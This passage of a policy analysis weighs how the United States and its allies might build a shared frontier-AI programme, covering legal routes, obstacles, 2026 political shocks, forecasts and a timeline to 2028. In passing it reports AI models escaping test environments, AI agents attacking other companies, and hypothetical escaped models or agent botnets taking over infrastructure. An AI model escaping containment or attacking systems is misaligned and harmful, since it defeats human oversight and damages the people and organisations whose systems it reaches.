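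The executive route could still produce a small shared programme. The Arms Export Control Act lets a president share the cost of developing defence equipment with NATO members and some other friendly countries, after notifying Congress. The United States and Britain could use the Act to share the cost of training a model that finds and repairs flaws in power-grid software, and agree that neither would release the model without the other's consent. The project would then meet the definition of a shared programme, because it would have joint funding and an agreed rule for decisions.

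Such a project would resemble the defensive work that Zelikow and colleagues suggested in 2024. Britain's latest budget included £500 million for cyber defences, protecting public services and testing frontier AI, so Britain could pay for part of a modest training run. A project like this is the most plausible way to get a shared programme before January 2029. It would give the two governments practice in making decisions together, but no control over the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are building.

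### What stands in the way

The companies have the most to lose from a large programme. Karpf noted that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares in 2026, boasted of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. Investors who bought shares on that prospect would object if a law reserved frontier models for a government project. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to put its mission before profit. Its rivals' shareholders may object more strongly, especially if Anthropic won the contract for the project.

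Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to what companies do together before Congress acts. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately agreed not to start a training run before March, a court might see three competitors restricting supply. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how developers could stop work together after a model failed a safety test, identifies antitrust law as a particular difficulty. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But a limit that Congress imposes is not a private agreement, and Congress could exempt a joint project from antitrust law in the act that set it up.

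Secrecy is harder to overcome. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. No allied government has a right to know what those models can do. Allies are unlikely to pay for a programme without examining the models it would start from, and American officials are unlikely to show them those models before they join. The Institute for Progress makes a similar choice about verification tools. It accepts that foreign governments would trust the tools more if they had helped develop them, but thinks speed probably matters more.

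The programme would also cost far more than anything Congress is now discussing. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI. The American share of MacAskill's project, at $520 billion, would be more than 6,000 times as much. Supporters could answer that the money would buy a stake in a very valuable technology, but private investors already supply such sums without asking taxpayers to contribute.

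Finally, officials who believe the United States is ahead see little reason to share control. Anthropic, which wants a coalition, also describes America and its allies as competing "from a position of great strength" and says they mainly need to avoid wasting that advantage. On this view, allies should help keep chips from China while American companies build the models.

Slower development would test that confidence. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months and calls it potentially fragile. If each new American model had to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next, and China did not wait, the delays would use up the whole lead after three or four generations. The loss should be smaller in practice, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait. Still, a president who accepted Amodei's plan would need either an agreement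 with China or tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the controls would depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. Those two countries could ask for a say over the models in return.

### Could a shock change the politics?

Forethought argues for having a design ready because a sudden change in political sentiment could make a shared programme possible. The cyber risks of 2026 are a partial test of this, and they did change sentiment quickly. In January the administration was still mainly removing rules. By spring, after Anthropic's Mythos had proved good at finding software flaws, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described the government as "sort of" regulating the deployment of models.

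The controls that followed were national and improvised. After the June order against Anthropic, officials found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). After the escapes from test environments in the summer, the White House obtained a voluntary accord from six companies and an incident channel with China. Only the NSA's encryption warning closely involved an ally, Britain, which had received a classified briefing on it. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new law on the subject eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

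So the evidence supports half of Forethought's claim. Alarm can overturn American policy within weeks, but in 2026 it led Washington to restrict foreign access to its models, partly because officials in a hurry use the powers they already have. One department can issue an export order in an afternoon, whereas a shared programme needs partners, money and the support of Congress. Forethought can reply that this is why a treaty should be drafted beforehand. A ready text would certainly help, but it would help more if some officials in Washington had already agreed to it.

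The shocks of 2026 were also mild. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies and that the economic damage was minimal. A worse event might have a different effect, depending on what it made Washington need:

- If thieves stole the weights of a frontier model from an American company, the government would probably take over its security. That could lead to a national project, with allies kept further away.
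- If an escaped model spread through data centres in a dozen countries, governments would need to shut it down together. They would have good reason to agree on joint safeguards.
- If a Chinese developer took a clear lead, Washington would want its allies' compute, researchers and hold over the chip supply. This seems the most likely trigger for a shared programme, much as Sputnik made the United States keener to work with Britain on nuclear weapons.
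- If AI caused mass unemployment or a deadly accident, voters might demand a halt. The Institute for Progress fears hasty measures such as a general ban on new data centres, which would leave little for a programme to build with.

### Forecasts

Published forecasts are more useful for judging how soon such a trigger might come than how governments would respond. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point at which AI "autonomously builds the next" generation. In a simple model by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. The Institute for Progress quotes all three forecasts. Altman's date is a company target, and Amodei's company would profit if he were right, so both forecasts deserve some scepticism.

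In September 2026, Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" (between March and September 2027) a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

If these forecasts are roughly right, the most important decisions about AI will come before the next president takes office. If METR's date is more accurate, a president elected in 2028 would have time to negotiate a programme properly. Allies cannot know which to expect, so they should prepare a small project that this administration might accept and a larger one to offer its successor.

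### Dates to watch

If the US budgeted for a training run with even one ally, that would be a better sign that it was moving towards a shared programme than another declaration about human control of AI.

| Date | Event | What would suggest movement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 meeting in Miami | Washington agrees to discuss the new standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish beforehand |
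| January 2027 | The new Congress sits | Committees consider allies' access to models as well as domestic rules |
| February 2027 | White House task force report and president's budget request due | Either one includes work with foreign governments on frontier models |
| During 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency | The Manchester Compact says what governments will do after a failed test |
| 1 October 2027 | US budget year 2028 begins | Congress has provided money for joint training or verification |
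| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | The company meets it, and Washington briefs allies on the result |
| Summer 2028 | Party conventions | Either party promises to build advanced AI with allies |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | The winner has named partners and a way to pay |
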